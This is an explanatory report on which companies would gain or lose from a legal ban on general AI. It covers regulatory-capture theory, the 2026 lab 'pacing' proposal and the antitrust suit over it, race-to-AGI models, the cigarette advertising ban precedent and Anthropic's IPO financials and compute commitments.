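# Which companies would profit from a ban on general AI

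## What a general-AI ban is and which companies it would touch

A general-AI ban would make it illegal to build or run artificial intelligence that is both autonomous and able to do most of the cognitive work that people do. Narrower AI, and AI that acts only under close human supervision, would stay legal. No country has such a law. People propose one mostly because they fear losing control of machines that outperform humans at nearly everything. But a ban would also move a great deal of money between companies, and those that gained would have a reason to defend it.

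*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, gives one of the fuller definitions. It describes the target as systems that combine autonomy (acting with little outside input), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at them), each at or above the level of the best human experts. A system that lacks any of the three falls outside the definition. A self-driving car does because it is narrow, as does a chatbot that answers questions on any subject but takes no actions, since it is general and perhaps very capable but not autonomous. Aguirre would exempt both from the severe legal liability he wants for systems that combine all three properties. He would have industry build "Tool AI" instead, such as coding assistants and research aids that remain under human control.

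An AI tool is a system that works in one field or acts only under close human direction, and a ban would permit it. A general agent is a system that pursues goals over many steps, across many kinds of work, with little supervision. A ban would take general agents off the market once they can do most cognitive work. Aguirre says governments must prohibit some development, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, but must manage powerful general systems through liability and safety standards. Prohibition and regulation would affect companies quite differently.

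### Slowdowns, licences and testing duties

Three milder policies often come up in the same debate. A slowdown means developing frontier AI more slowly, whether companies agree to it among themselves or a government imposes it. Its advocates, including the lab leaders who called for one in September 2026, refer to it as "pacing". A licensing regime requires a company to get a government permit before it trains or sells certain systems. A safety-testing duty lets any company sell a system after showing that it passes the required tests.

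All three policies leave a market for general agents, whereas a ban closes that market to every company, including those that lead it. This difference is easy to miss because most public argument about who gains from AI regulation concerns the milder policies. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) observes that most commentators on AI use "regulatory capture" for one scenario, in which established firms back strict rules such as licensing to keep newcomers out. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes a broader argument of the same type: laws written for one technology tend to entrench incumbents because large, well-organised firms help to shape them.

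Both arguments are about firms that can still legally sell the regulated product. They apply to a ban only if the incumbent has something else to sell that the ban protects, which varies by company.

### The companies

Six groups have something at stake. The examples below are illustrations, and several of the companies belong in more than one row.

| Group | Examples | What it sells | How a ban would reach it |
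|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Access to the most capable general models | Directly: it could not build or sell general agents |
| Narrow-tool firms | Salesforce, Adobe, Intuit | Software or AI for one kind of task, such as customer records, design or tax returns | Through competition: general agents could displace its product |
| Application companies | Harvey (legal work), Lovable (building websites and apps) | Products that run on models from frontier labs or open releases | Through supply: it would have different models to build on |
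| Hyperscalers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Computing power and other cloud services | Through demand for computing |
| Chip makers | Nvidia, AMD, TSMC | Processors for training and running models | Through demand, and perhaps through enforcement |
| Open-weight developers | DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba | Services around models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run | Directly, where a model counts as a general agent |

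Chip makers could help enforce a ban because there are so few of them. Aguirre points out that only ASML makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, that TSMC manufactures the vast majority of those chips, and that only a few firms, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, turn them into AI hardware. He proposes using this bottleneck to verify limits on computing. A chip maker could therefore lose customers because of a ban while gaining a role in enforcing it.

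Google belongs to several of these groups. It trains frontier models, sells cloud services, designs AI chips and owns part of a rival lab, Anthropic. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to an amended filing for Anthropic's stock-market flotation in November 2026, Google would own 13.7% of the company after the offering and Amazon 14.7%, both without votes. At the offer range of $70 to $78 a share, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* (2026) put Google's holding at $125 billion to $140 billion, about 3.6% to 4% of the market value of its parent, Alphabet. Alphabet would therefore still have far more at stake in its own businesses than in Anthropic's shares.

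Amazon's position is similarly mixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services through April 2036, whether or not it uses them. Anthropic also earned 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through the cloud arms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop competing models. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that the chip makers Nvidia and AMD also bought shares in the private sale alongside Anthropic's flotation.

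So it is safer to treat the groups as lines of business than as sets of companies. A ban could raise the value of one division of Google and cut the value of another, and Alphabet's shareholders would gain only if the rise were larger than the cut.

### Earning more, favouring a ban and paying to keep one

People who say that a company "would benefit" from a ban may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

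They may mean that the company would earn more. The right comparison is with what it would earn without the ban, which may be very different from what it earns today. A lab could double its current revenue by selling AI tools under a ban and still be much poorer than if it had sold general agents.

People who say a company would benefit from a ban may mean that its leaders would favour it. The leaders' view would depend only partly on profit. An executive might support a ban that lowers earnings because they fear a catastrophe, or oppose a profitable one because rivals abroad would ignore it or because the next ban might cover the company's own products.

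Or they may mean that the company would spend money to keep the ban in force, which does not follow from the other two meanings. Olson (2008) explains why in *collective action*, an entry in an economics dictionary. If a rule benefits every firm in a group, each firm enjoys the benefit whether or not it helped pay for the lobbying, so each has a reason to let the others pay. In a group of two equal firms, each receives half the return on what it spends, and in a group of ten, each receives a tenth.

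Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a ban is worth $10 billion to a group of firms, and that a $200 million campaign would raise the ban's chance of surviving by five percentage points. The campaign is worth $500 million to the group. If the group is two equal firms, each stands to gain $250 million, and either would pay for the whole campaign alone. If it is ten equal firms, each stands to gain $50 million, and none would pay for it alone. But if one of the ten would receive 60% of the benefit, that firm stands to gain $300 million and pays for the campaign, while the other nine benefit without paying, which Olson calls the "exploitation of the great by the small".

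Olson's earlier book, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), uses the same reasoning to argue that single industries lobby so effectively because most contain only a handful of firms. Business as a whole is a large group and organises about as badly as other large groups. If this holds for a general-AI ban, the companies that gain most may not be its strongest defenders. There are few frontier labs, hyperscalers and leading chip makers. Narrow-tool firms and application companies are far more numerous and sell unrelated products, so they could gain a great deal between them and still defend the ban weakly, unless a few large ones had enough at stake to pay the others' share of the lobbying.

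Share prices are evidence about expected earnings. Public statements help show what executives favour, and lobbying budgets help show what they will pay for. All of this evidence is indirect because none of it concerns an actual general-AI ban.

### Why an industry might want a prohibition

The idea that companies seek regulation owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it operates mainly for their benefit. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from Olson the conclusion that a compact group of producers will usually out-organise consumers. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitutes for its product (or in favour of goods that go with it), and help in fixing prices. Cash is less attractive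 because every new entrant will claim a share, so Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. His examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which allowed no new trunk airlines in the decades after its creation in 1938.

Control over entry is the mechanism behind the familiar suspicion of AI licensing. A general-AI ban fits better under substitutes, where Stigler's short example is butter producers who want to suppress margarine. His long example is the railroads and the truck. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, and Stigler asked whether the limits followed the interests of the parties concerned. He fitted an equation of the form

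weight limit = a + b × (trucks per 1,000 farm workers) + c × (average length of rail haul) + d × (share of roads with a good surface)

Trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances, so if railroads influenced weight limits, states with long rail hauls should have allowed heavier trucks, and they did. The three variables together accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks in 48 states, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. These correlations cannot prove that railroads wrote the rules. The limits in Texas and Louisiana are stronger evidence. Both states capped payloads at 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railroad stations, where they competed with trains, and at 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one.

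The parallel for AI would be a firm that sells an older or narrower product and gains when the law holds back a more general rival. The comparison is inexact because the states restricted trucks but did not ban them.

Stigler accepted that some regulation hurts the industry it governs, and he cited the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's less absolute view, that rules that do some good for health or safety can still reduce competition. Drug makers in the United States, for example, must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large established firms bear that cost far more easily than small innovators. This example is most relevant to testing duties, but it also shows that a rule can serve the public while enriching particular companies.

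Bruce Yandle gave that combination its best-known name in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He observed that two groups support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays: Baptists, who object to drinking, and bootleggers, who sell illegally while the lawful sellers are shut. The moral case gives politicians a public reason to act, and the commercial backers benefit from the same rule. Yandle, who began reviewing proposed regulations for the federal government in 1976, recalled that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and occasionally feared that the reviewers would remove them. This is one official's recollection, not a count of cases, but it suggests that firms may want to keep such rules as well as obtain them. In a campaign for a general-AI ban, people like Aguirre would be the Baptists, and the bootleggers would be firms whose products remained on sale, though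 these firms would be selling legally.

A ban that enriches some companies is not necessarily regulatory capture. Stigler never used that phrase in his 1971 article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By that definition, a ban that protected the public and only incidentally enriched Adobe would not be capture, but successful lobbying by companies against a beneficial ban could be. In most of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held in early 2024, experts worried more that industry would obtain weak regulation, or none, than that it would obtain too much. The sample was small and excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

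The question of who would profit has four main answers. The first is that the leading frontier labs would, because a ban would preserve their lead and spare them the cost of a race. The second is that those labs would lose heavily, because their value rests on general agents they could no longer sell. The third is that companies making narrow AI tools would profit most, because a ban would remove the products most likely to replace theirs. The fourth is that some cloud, chip and application companies would gain and others would lose, because a ban would cut demand for the most general systems while protecting or enlarging the market for AI tools.

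## The view that the leading labs would profit because a ban would fix their lead

People who hold this view have mostly argued about a slowdown rather than a ban, because that is what the lab leaders asked for. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry and the US government to "pace the frontier", and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Critics answered that the leading companies wanted everyone to stop while they were still ahead. If the critics are right about a slowdown, their argument may also apply to a ban on general AI, which would stop the same race by law.

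The most prominent critic was David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In a post of 13 September, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had "a duopoly on frontier intelligence" and should stop pretending that antitrust law must be suspended "so you can form a cartel". He had made a similar charge in October 2025, when, according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*, he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture "based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that he said were damaging startups.

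Sacks told the two labs to go ahead and slow down. He argued that it would be good business because they could face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and because customers already prefer predictable models. But he objected to the labs' accompanying requests for an antitrust waiver, a regulatory approval process, and outside evaluators with power over competitors not at the frontier. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

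Smaller developers objected that a slowdown would itself favour the leading labs. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, an open-source developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, said that in a freeze "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the few labs that already have the most computing power, capital and distribution. Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, said people should be sceptical of any company that asks for regulation protecting its own position. All three have commercial reasons to say so. NPR mentions no such stake for Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, who feared that smaller companies would have to close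 or sell themselves to an incumbent.

These critics describe three separate ways the leading labs might profit. A freeze might keep the best existing model ahead of its competitors, compliance costs might burden small rivals more, and a common limit might end spending that each lab does only because the others do.

### Keeping today's best model on top

Bellamy estimated that his institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. While development continues, a lab in that position could catch up through a better idea or a mistake by the leader. If everyone stopped, the gap would remain. Customers who want the strongest model would have one or two places to buy it, and the sellers would no longer risk losing them to a better one. Bellamy thought this would matter especially because both leaders were preparing to sell shares to the public.

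The lead that a freeze would preserve has not always been secure. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted at least five frontier labs and said that every week one of them overtook another on some benchmark. If he was right, a freeze then would have rewarded whichever lab happened to be ahead. Sacks, writing six months later, saw only two companies at the frontier.

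"Freeze" can also mean two different rules. One would require every developer to stop at its current level, leaving Bellamy's institute six months behind. The other would bar anyone from going beyond the best existing systems but let less advanced developers keep improving. The institute would then catch up in about six months if it maintained its pace, and the leaders would have nothing better to offer by then.

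A general-AI ban is closer to the second rule, since any company could build up to the legal limit. The leaders would keep their lead until the others reached that limit.

Prices suggest that this might not take long in some kinds of work. Asianet Newsable's *AI Is Experiencing Its First Deflationary Shock* describes open-weight models narrowing the gap while the cost of running models falls. Its main example is GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which reportedly matches leading proprietary models at coding for roughly one-sixth of the cost. That figure comes partly from Z.ai, so it deserves some caution. But buyers are tracking their spending and sending work to cheaper models where they can, which suggests those models are often good enough. Microsoft reportedly began cancelling most of its licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to save money.

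A lab can charge a premium only while its model is visibly better than its rivals' models. Since rivals keep catching up, it has to keep releasing better ones. A ceiling on capability would stop it from doing so, but rivals could still catch up. Once several companies sold models at the legal limit, competition would push the price down towards the cost of running them. The leaders would therefore want a ban that also held back the followers, for instance by forbidding the release of powerful open-weight models.

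Some critics suspect that the leading labs' real aim is to protect their lead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that open models may be the target of the proposed regulation, though it acknowledges that Amodei does not mention them. It adds that an agreement with China would free the American labs from cheap competitors such as DeepSeek and Kimi K3. This is speculation about motive, but the leading labs would gain far more from a rule if it bound Chinese and open-weight developers as tightly as it bound them.

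A freeze would benefit the two labs only if their lead would otherwise shrink. Sacks noted that they claim to be pulling further ahead because their systems now help to build the next ones. If they are, a freeze would deny them the larger lead they would have had next year.

### Compliance costs that weigh more on small rivals

Salop and Scheffman set out the general theory in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm can weaken its competitors by selling below cost until they give up, which loses money now in the hope of charging more later, or by raising their costs. Raising their costs can pay off at once, and it works even if the competitors survive, because firms with higher costs sell less or charge more, and either response lets the first firm raise its price or its sales.

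The firm may even have reason to lobby for a rule that raises its own costs. In the simplest case, where one dominant firm faces many small ones, the dominant firm profits if the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more than its average cost. For example, if a rule adds $4 to small firms' cost per unit and $1 to the dominant firm's, and the market price then rises by $3, the dominant firm earns $2 more on each unit.

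Many compliance costs are fixed, meaning they stay about the same however much a firm sells. To use invented figures, a $50 million annual safety audit would take 0.25% of the revenue of a lab earning $20 billion, and 25% of the revenue of a developer earning $200 million. A fixed cost gives the remaining firms no direct reason to raise their prices. It helps the leader by driving out small rivals or deterring new ones from starting, which is the danger The American Conservative emphasises.

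Amodei replies that the rules Anthropic supports would slow the frontier labs and leave room for smaller rivals, because they cover only the most advanced models and exempt companies below set levels of revenue or training spending (as reported in Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation*, 2026). He has a point on the arithmetic above, because if the small developer is exempt, the audit raises only the leader's costs, which helps the small developer compete.

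*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This reply is weaker than the one above, because an industry can thrive while its small firms disappear.

But even with an exemption for small firms, a growing company would cross the threshold at about the time it began to threaten the leaders, and would then face the full cost with less revenue than they have. The American Conservative also cites a precedent from the Depression, when Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high. He tried to limit his plan to firms with at least 50 employees, but exempting smaller firms did not change its purpose.

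Under a ban, companies could not buy permits for general agents, but a company selling an AI tool might still have to prove that its product was only a tool. If regulators demanded expensive evidence, a lab with large legal and testing departments could supply it more easily than a startup. The fixed costs of compliance would then favour the lab again, this time in the market for AI tools. A ban that relied on simple tests, such as a limit on the computing power used in training, would give the lab much less of this advantage.

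### A race that no firm can leave alone

The third mechanism is lower spending, which could benefit the leading labs even if small rivals were unharmed. Frontier labs spend enormous sums on training, partly because their competitors do. The American Conservative argues that pacing would let them cut this spending without fear of being overtaken. In July 2026, senior employees of several labs signed a statement that referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

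*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. The working paper is by the economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago and Mattias Polborn of Vanderbilt University, and is summarised by UChicago Harris (2026). In the model, each firm believes that arriving first is enormously valuable, and each divides its resources between speed and safety. Careless development by any firm may cause a catastrophe that hurts them all. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

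A small example with invented numbers shows how the incentives work. It is much simpler than the economists' model. Two firms compete for a prize worth 100 to whichever gets there first, and a catastrophe costs each of them 150. A firm's expected payoff is

(chance of winning) × (chance of no catastrophe) × 100 − (chance of catastrophe) × 150

Suppose two firms are equally likely to win if they move at the same speed, but if only one slows down, it wins a quarter of the time.

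| What the firms do | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 40% | −30 each |
| One slows, the other races | 36% | −38 for the slow firm, −6 for the fast one |
| One quits, the other races | 30% | −45 for the firm that quits, 25 for the other |
| Both slow | 10% | 30 each |

When both firms race, each expects to lose 30, and both would be better off if neither had started. But a firm that quits while its rival continues expects to lose 45, because it gives up its chance of the prize and the catastrophe may still happen. This is why firms in the Chicago model may keep racing even when the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. As Dziuda explains, a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

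In the example, slowing down alone is also a mistake if the rival keeps racing, since it turns a loss of 30 into a loss of 38. But if one firm commits to slowing and the other believes it, the other slows too, because it would get 30 from slowing and −6 from racing. Each firm then ends up 60 better off than if both had raced. If the other firm suspected its rival of secretly racing, it would do better to race as well. The Chicago economists likewise find that believable restraint by one firm should lead its competitors to slow down, and that this can leave every firm better off.

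The same need for trust explains why critics dislike the outside evaluators that Amodei wants placed inside the labs. A cartel, like a safety agreement, has to catch members who cheat. The American Conservative compares the evaluators to the published rates that railroads once lobbied for, which let each railroad see whether another was secretly undercutting it. Since verification would help both a safety agreement and a cartel, a lab's demand for it doesn't show which one the lab wants.

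Bueno de Mesquita concludes that firms' calls for industry-wide rules need not be purely public-spirited, since common limits relieve the firms of the pressure to neglect safety. That helps the critics a little, as it gives the labs a selfish reason to want limits. But in this model the reason is mostly that the firms want to avoid a catastrophe, which is hardly a gain at the public's expense. The model also gives some support to policies that smaller developers would hate. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress.

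*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating AGI as an investment that firms must decide when to make. It describes a "suicide region", conditions in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. It also finds that well-designed legal liability could deter unsafe deployment. Its result applies to races in which the winner takes a very large prize and later arrivals get little. If followers can soon sell something nearly as good at a fraction of the price, being first is worth less and the pressure to race is weaker.

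Unlike a shared slowdown, a ban on general AI would remove the prize along with the risk. If the ban worked perfectly, each firm in the example would receive zero from AGI, which is better than the −30 from an all-out race but worse than the 30 from a slow one. A firm would prefer the ban to an all-out race only if it put the chance of catastrophe in that race above 25%. At 5%, it would expect to gain 40 by racing, all of which it would lose under a ban. In this model, labs therefore have reason to want a shared slowdown, but to want a ban only if they are very pessimistic and cannot get the slowdown.

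### The cigarette advertising ban

A legal ban may have ended a costly contest between rivals in the tobacco industry. Congress banned cigarette advertising on American television and radio from 2 January 1971. Manufacturers had used those advertisements largely to take smokers from one another, so a company that stopped alone risked losing customers, but if all of them stopped together, each would lose little. In July 1969 the industry had offered to stop these advertisements voluntarily if Congress gave it antitrust immunity to do so, but Congress passed the ban instead.

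Tobacco companies seem to have profited from the ban on TV cigarette advertising. Mitchell and Mulherin (1988), in *Finessing the Political System*, found that tobacco share prices rose in response to the ban. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, found that afterward market shares became more stable, the industry's concentration stopped declining, and profit margins widened. This is what the lock-in argument predicts, because established brands kept their customers while new brands lost the quickest way to become known.

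Lower advertising spending was probably only part of the reason share prices rose. Federal Trade Commission figures show cigarette advertising falling from about $361 million in 1970 to about $252 million in 1971, but the companies moved much of their effort into print and billboards, and by 1974 the total was rising again. The companies also benefited because most anti-smoking messages disappeared from the air. Since 1967, broadcasters had been required to give airtime to those messages if they carried cigarette advertisements. The effects of lower spending and fewer anti-smoking messages cannot be separated using share prices alone.

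The cigarette case supports the idea that companies can profit from a ban that binds all of them, but it applies only partly to AI. Congress banned a form of cigarette advertising and left cigarettes on sale. Advertising that mainly moves smokers between brands adds little to the industry's total earnings, whereas AI research produces better models and new customers. If the labs all stopped research, they would save money but lose the products it would have led to.

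The comparison with tobacco works best if AI tools earn the labs' money, as cigarettes did for the tobacco companies, and the race towards general agents mostly uses it up, as advertising did. It fails if the labs expect general agents to earn most of their future profits. The tobacco companies also kept competing in whatever ways the law still allowed, and labs under a ban could similarly spend their savings on a race to build the best AI tools.

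### The antitrust suit

The tobacco companies asked for antitrust immunity because an agreement between competitors to restrain themselves may be illegal even if its purpose is good. Amodei raised the same problem in his essay and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies.

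On 18 September 2026, six days after the essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all such subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development, chiefly through the public exchange of 12 September, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They also cite the July statement by lab employees as an earlier stage of the coordination.

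To win, they would have to show that there was an agreement, and executives endorsing one another's ideas in public is not obviously one. They would probably also have to answer the argument that some cooperation between rivals doesn't harm customers. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, says the test is whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers by restricting output, coordinating prices, excluding others or suppressing innovation. A joint decision to release better models more slowly could plausibly count as restricting output or suppressing innovation.

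The case was still at a procedural stage in November. In October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other defendants and take its dispute to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November, the judge had refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision did not settle whether anyone broke the law.

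The suit has little direct bearing on a general-AI ban. The plaintiffs object to private agreements between labs, not to a lab slowing down on its own or to the labs asking Congress for regulation. If Congress passed a ban, the labs could all obey it without needing a waiver. Legislation would have this advantage over a pact for labs that wanted a common limit.

### From a slowdown to a ban

Most of these arguments about a slowdown, like those about licensing, assume that the labs keep selling their best models. Under a general-AI ban, the leader's main advantage could be in a product that no company is allowed to sell.

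Even Sacks, the best-known accuser of the labs, treated a slowdown partly as an alternative to a ban. He wrote that pacing would create room for a more intelligent conversation than Senator Bernie Sanders's call to "shut it all down". President Trump wondered why the labs wanted regulation that would, "if strongly implemented", bankrupt them.

The lock-in argument can survive the move to a ban in a narrower form. A ban would not take away the assets that Frosst listed: the leading labs would still have more computing power, capital and distribution than Cohere, and they could turn all of it to AI tools. They could also stop paying for the race towards more general systems. Whether they came out ahead would depend on a sum:

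gain from a ban = spending saved + extra profit on AI tools − profit lost on general agents

The three mechanisms affect the first two terms. Cheap open-weight models would limit the second term because they would compete in the same legal market. None of the critics has tried to estimate the third term, which could easily be larger than the other two combined for a lab whose investors are paying for general agents.

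## The view that the labs would lose because their value rests on general agents

How much a lab would lose by giving up general agents depends on how much of its value comes from them. The best public evidence is in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 before offering shares to the public, and in an amendment it filed a week later. Anthropic already has large sales, but it has committed to spending far more than it earns because it expects to become several times larger. If that growth is to come from general agents, a ban would prevent it while Anthropic remained committed to the spending.

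### What Anthropic earns and what its shares cost

Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the amended filing that revenue was almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The company made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, followed by an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2 billion non-cash charge for its donation-matching programme.

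Anthropic also reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but this is a poor measure of its business. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* attributes $94 billion of the loss to changes in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) and similar instruments. The notes became more valuable as the company's valuation rose, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss.

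Investors have paid for much more than the present business. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* reports a price that values Anthropic at more than $1.4 trillion, about 21 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, though the company only roughly breaks even. Reuters, cited in 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, found some current and potential investors valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in late October, down from about $2 trillion a week earlier. Sales could not have changed that much in a week, so most of the drop must have come from investors' expectations of the future.

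The prospectus does not divide revenue into general agents and AI tools, but how customers pay gives some idea of where the growth comes from. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* puts usage-based sales at about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Much of the growth came from businesses using Claude, Anthropic's model, to write software and handle office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Many of them pay per token, a small unit of text, code or images that the model reads or writes. Existing customers are also using Claude much more. For every $100 they spent a year earlier, they would now be spending roughly $900, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

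An agent that works alone for hours uses far more tokens than a chatbot that answers one question at a time. If a ban required a person to supervise every task closely, the time people had to supervise would limit how much Anthropic could sell. So a ban could reduce revenue even from customers who kept using the same model for the same kind of work.

### Contracts that Anthropic must pay whatever it uses

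The amended filing puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing. CNN Chile reports that about $447.5 billion is due before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. The payments would therefore average about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup what it has agreed to spend.

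A ban would make the contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel especially expensive. Press totals of about $417 billion, $450 billion and $475 billion differ because reporters counted different things.

The lowest figure probably comes from Reuters, which counted at least $518 billion of commitments over ten years. It said that about 80% of them were commitments Anthropic either could not cancel or had to pay for whether or not it used the capacity. That makes roughly $414 billion.

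The $450 billion is the Wall Street Journal's total for cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Most, but not all, of these agreements are non-cancellable. The Journal worked from an early draft and put the Microsoft commitment at $31 billion, but the published prospectus gives at least $44.9 billion.

The $475 billion matches the sum of five contracts listed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*: Broadcom ($161.2 billion), Google ($114.5 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($44.9 billion) and the smaller cloud company Nscale ($44.6 billion). Anthropic can leave these contracts only in narrow circumstances, such as a supplier's failure to deliver.

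Larger totals include contracts that Anthropic could end early. In *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, the New York Times reporters Muppidi and Hirsch give a total of up to $807 billion, including a SpaceXAI deal worth up to $120.5 billion that either side can end with 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion is higher partly because it includes contracts signed after the first filing, and because the Google commitment had risen to $121.3 billion.

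Most of Anthropic's customers have made no such promises. Five of them supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Muppidi and Hirsch note that many customers can cut their spending at any time. If a ban reduced annual revenue by a third (an invented figure), from $68 billion to $45 billion, Anthropic could drop the SpaceXAI deal, which costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. It would still owe Broadcom, Google, Amazon and the others for capacity it had ordered for a much larger business.

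These contracts weaken one of the main arguments that labs would profit from a ban, which is that they could stop paying for the race. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, so in principle a ban could save it a lot. But a lab that has contracted for chips saves nothing by leaving them idle. It would have to find other work for them or resell the time, probably while other labs were trying to do the same. The contracts or the new law might release labs from some of these commitments. Otherwise, much of the saving would come only as the contracts expired, in some cases after 2033.

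Outsiders know less about OpenAI's contracts, because it has filed for a stock-market listing confidentially and will probably not list until 2027. The argument applies to OpenAI to the extent that it has also bought computing power years ahead on terms it cannot escape. The argument applies less to Google DeepMind, whose parent has other large businesses that could use spare chips.

### Products that last for months

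Anthropic's contracts run for up to ten years, but its models go out of date much sooner. In September 2026 it was selling Opus 5.5, which it said cost customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1, which cost about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical workloads. When the price of a task falls that quickly, a lab's revenue grows only if customers give it many more tasks, or harder ones.

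Revenue growth also seems to depend on selling one of the best models. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026, and by 47% between the second and third. The commentator thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of three successive models, Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. He expected Opus 5.5 to restore growth in the fourth quarter.

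If he is right, a ban could hurt Anthropic even if it left every existing product legal. Once rivals had reached the legal limit too, Anthropic would be paying for computing power in 2033 with revenue from products that competitors had matched years before.

Understanding AI also raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. In that case the company would struggle to pay for its contracts with or without a ban. A ban would cost it less, because it would have less growth to lose. But saturation might also make general agents more important to Anthropic, because they are the most obvious new product it could sell.

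### AI that builds its successors

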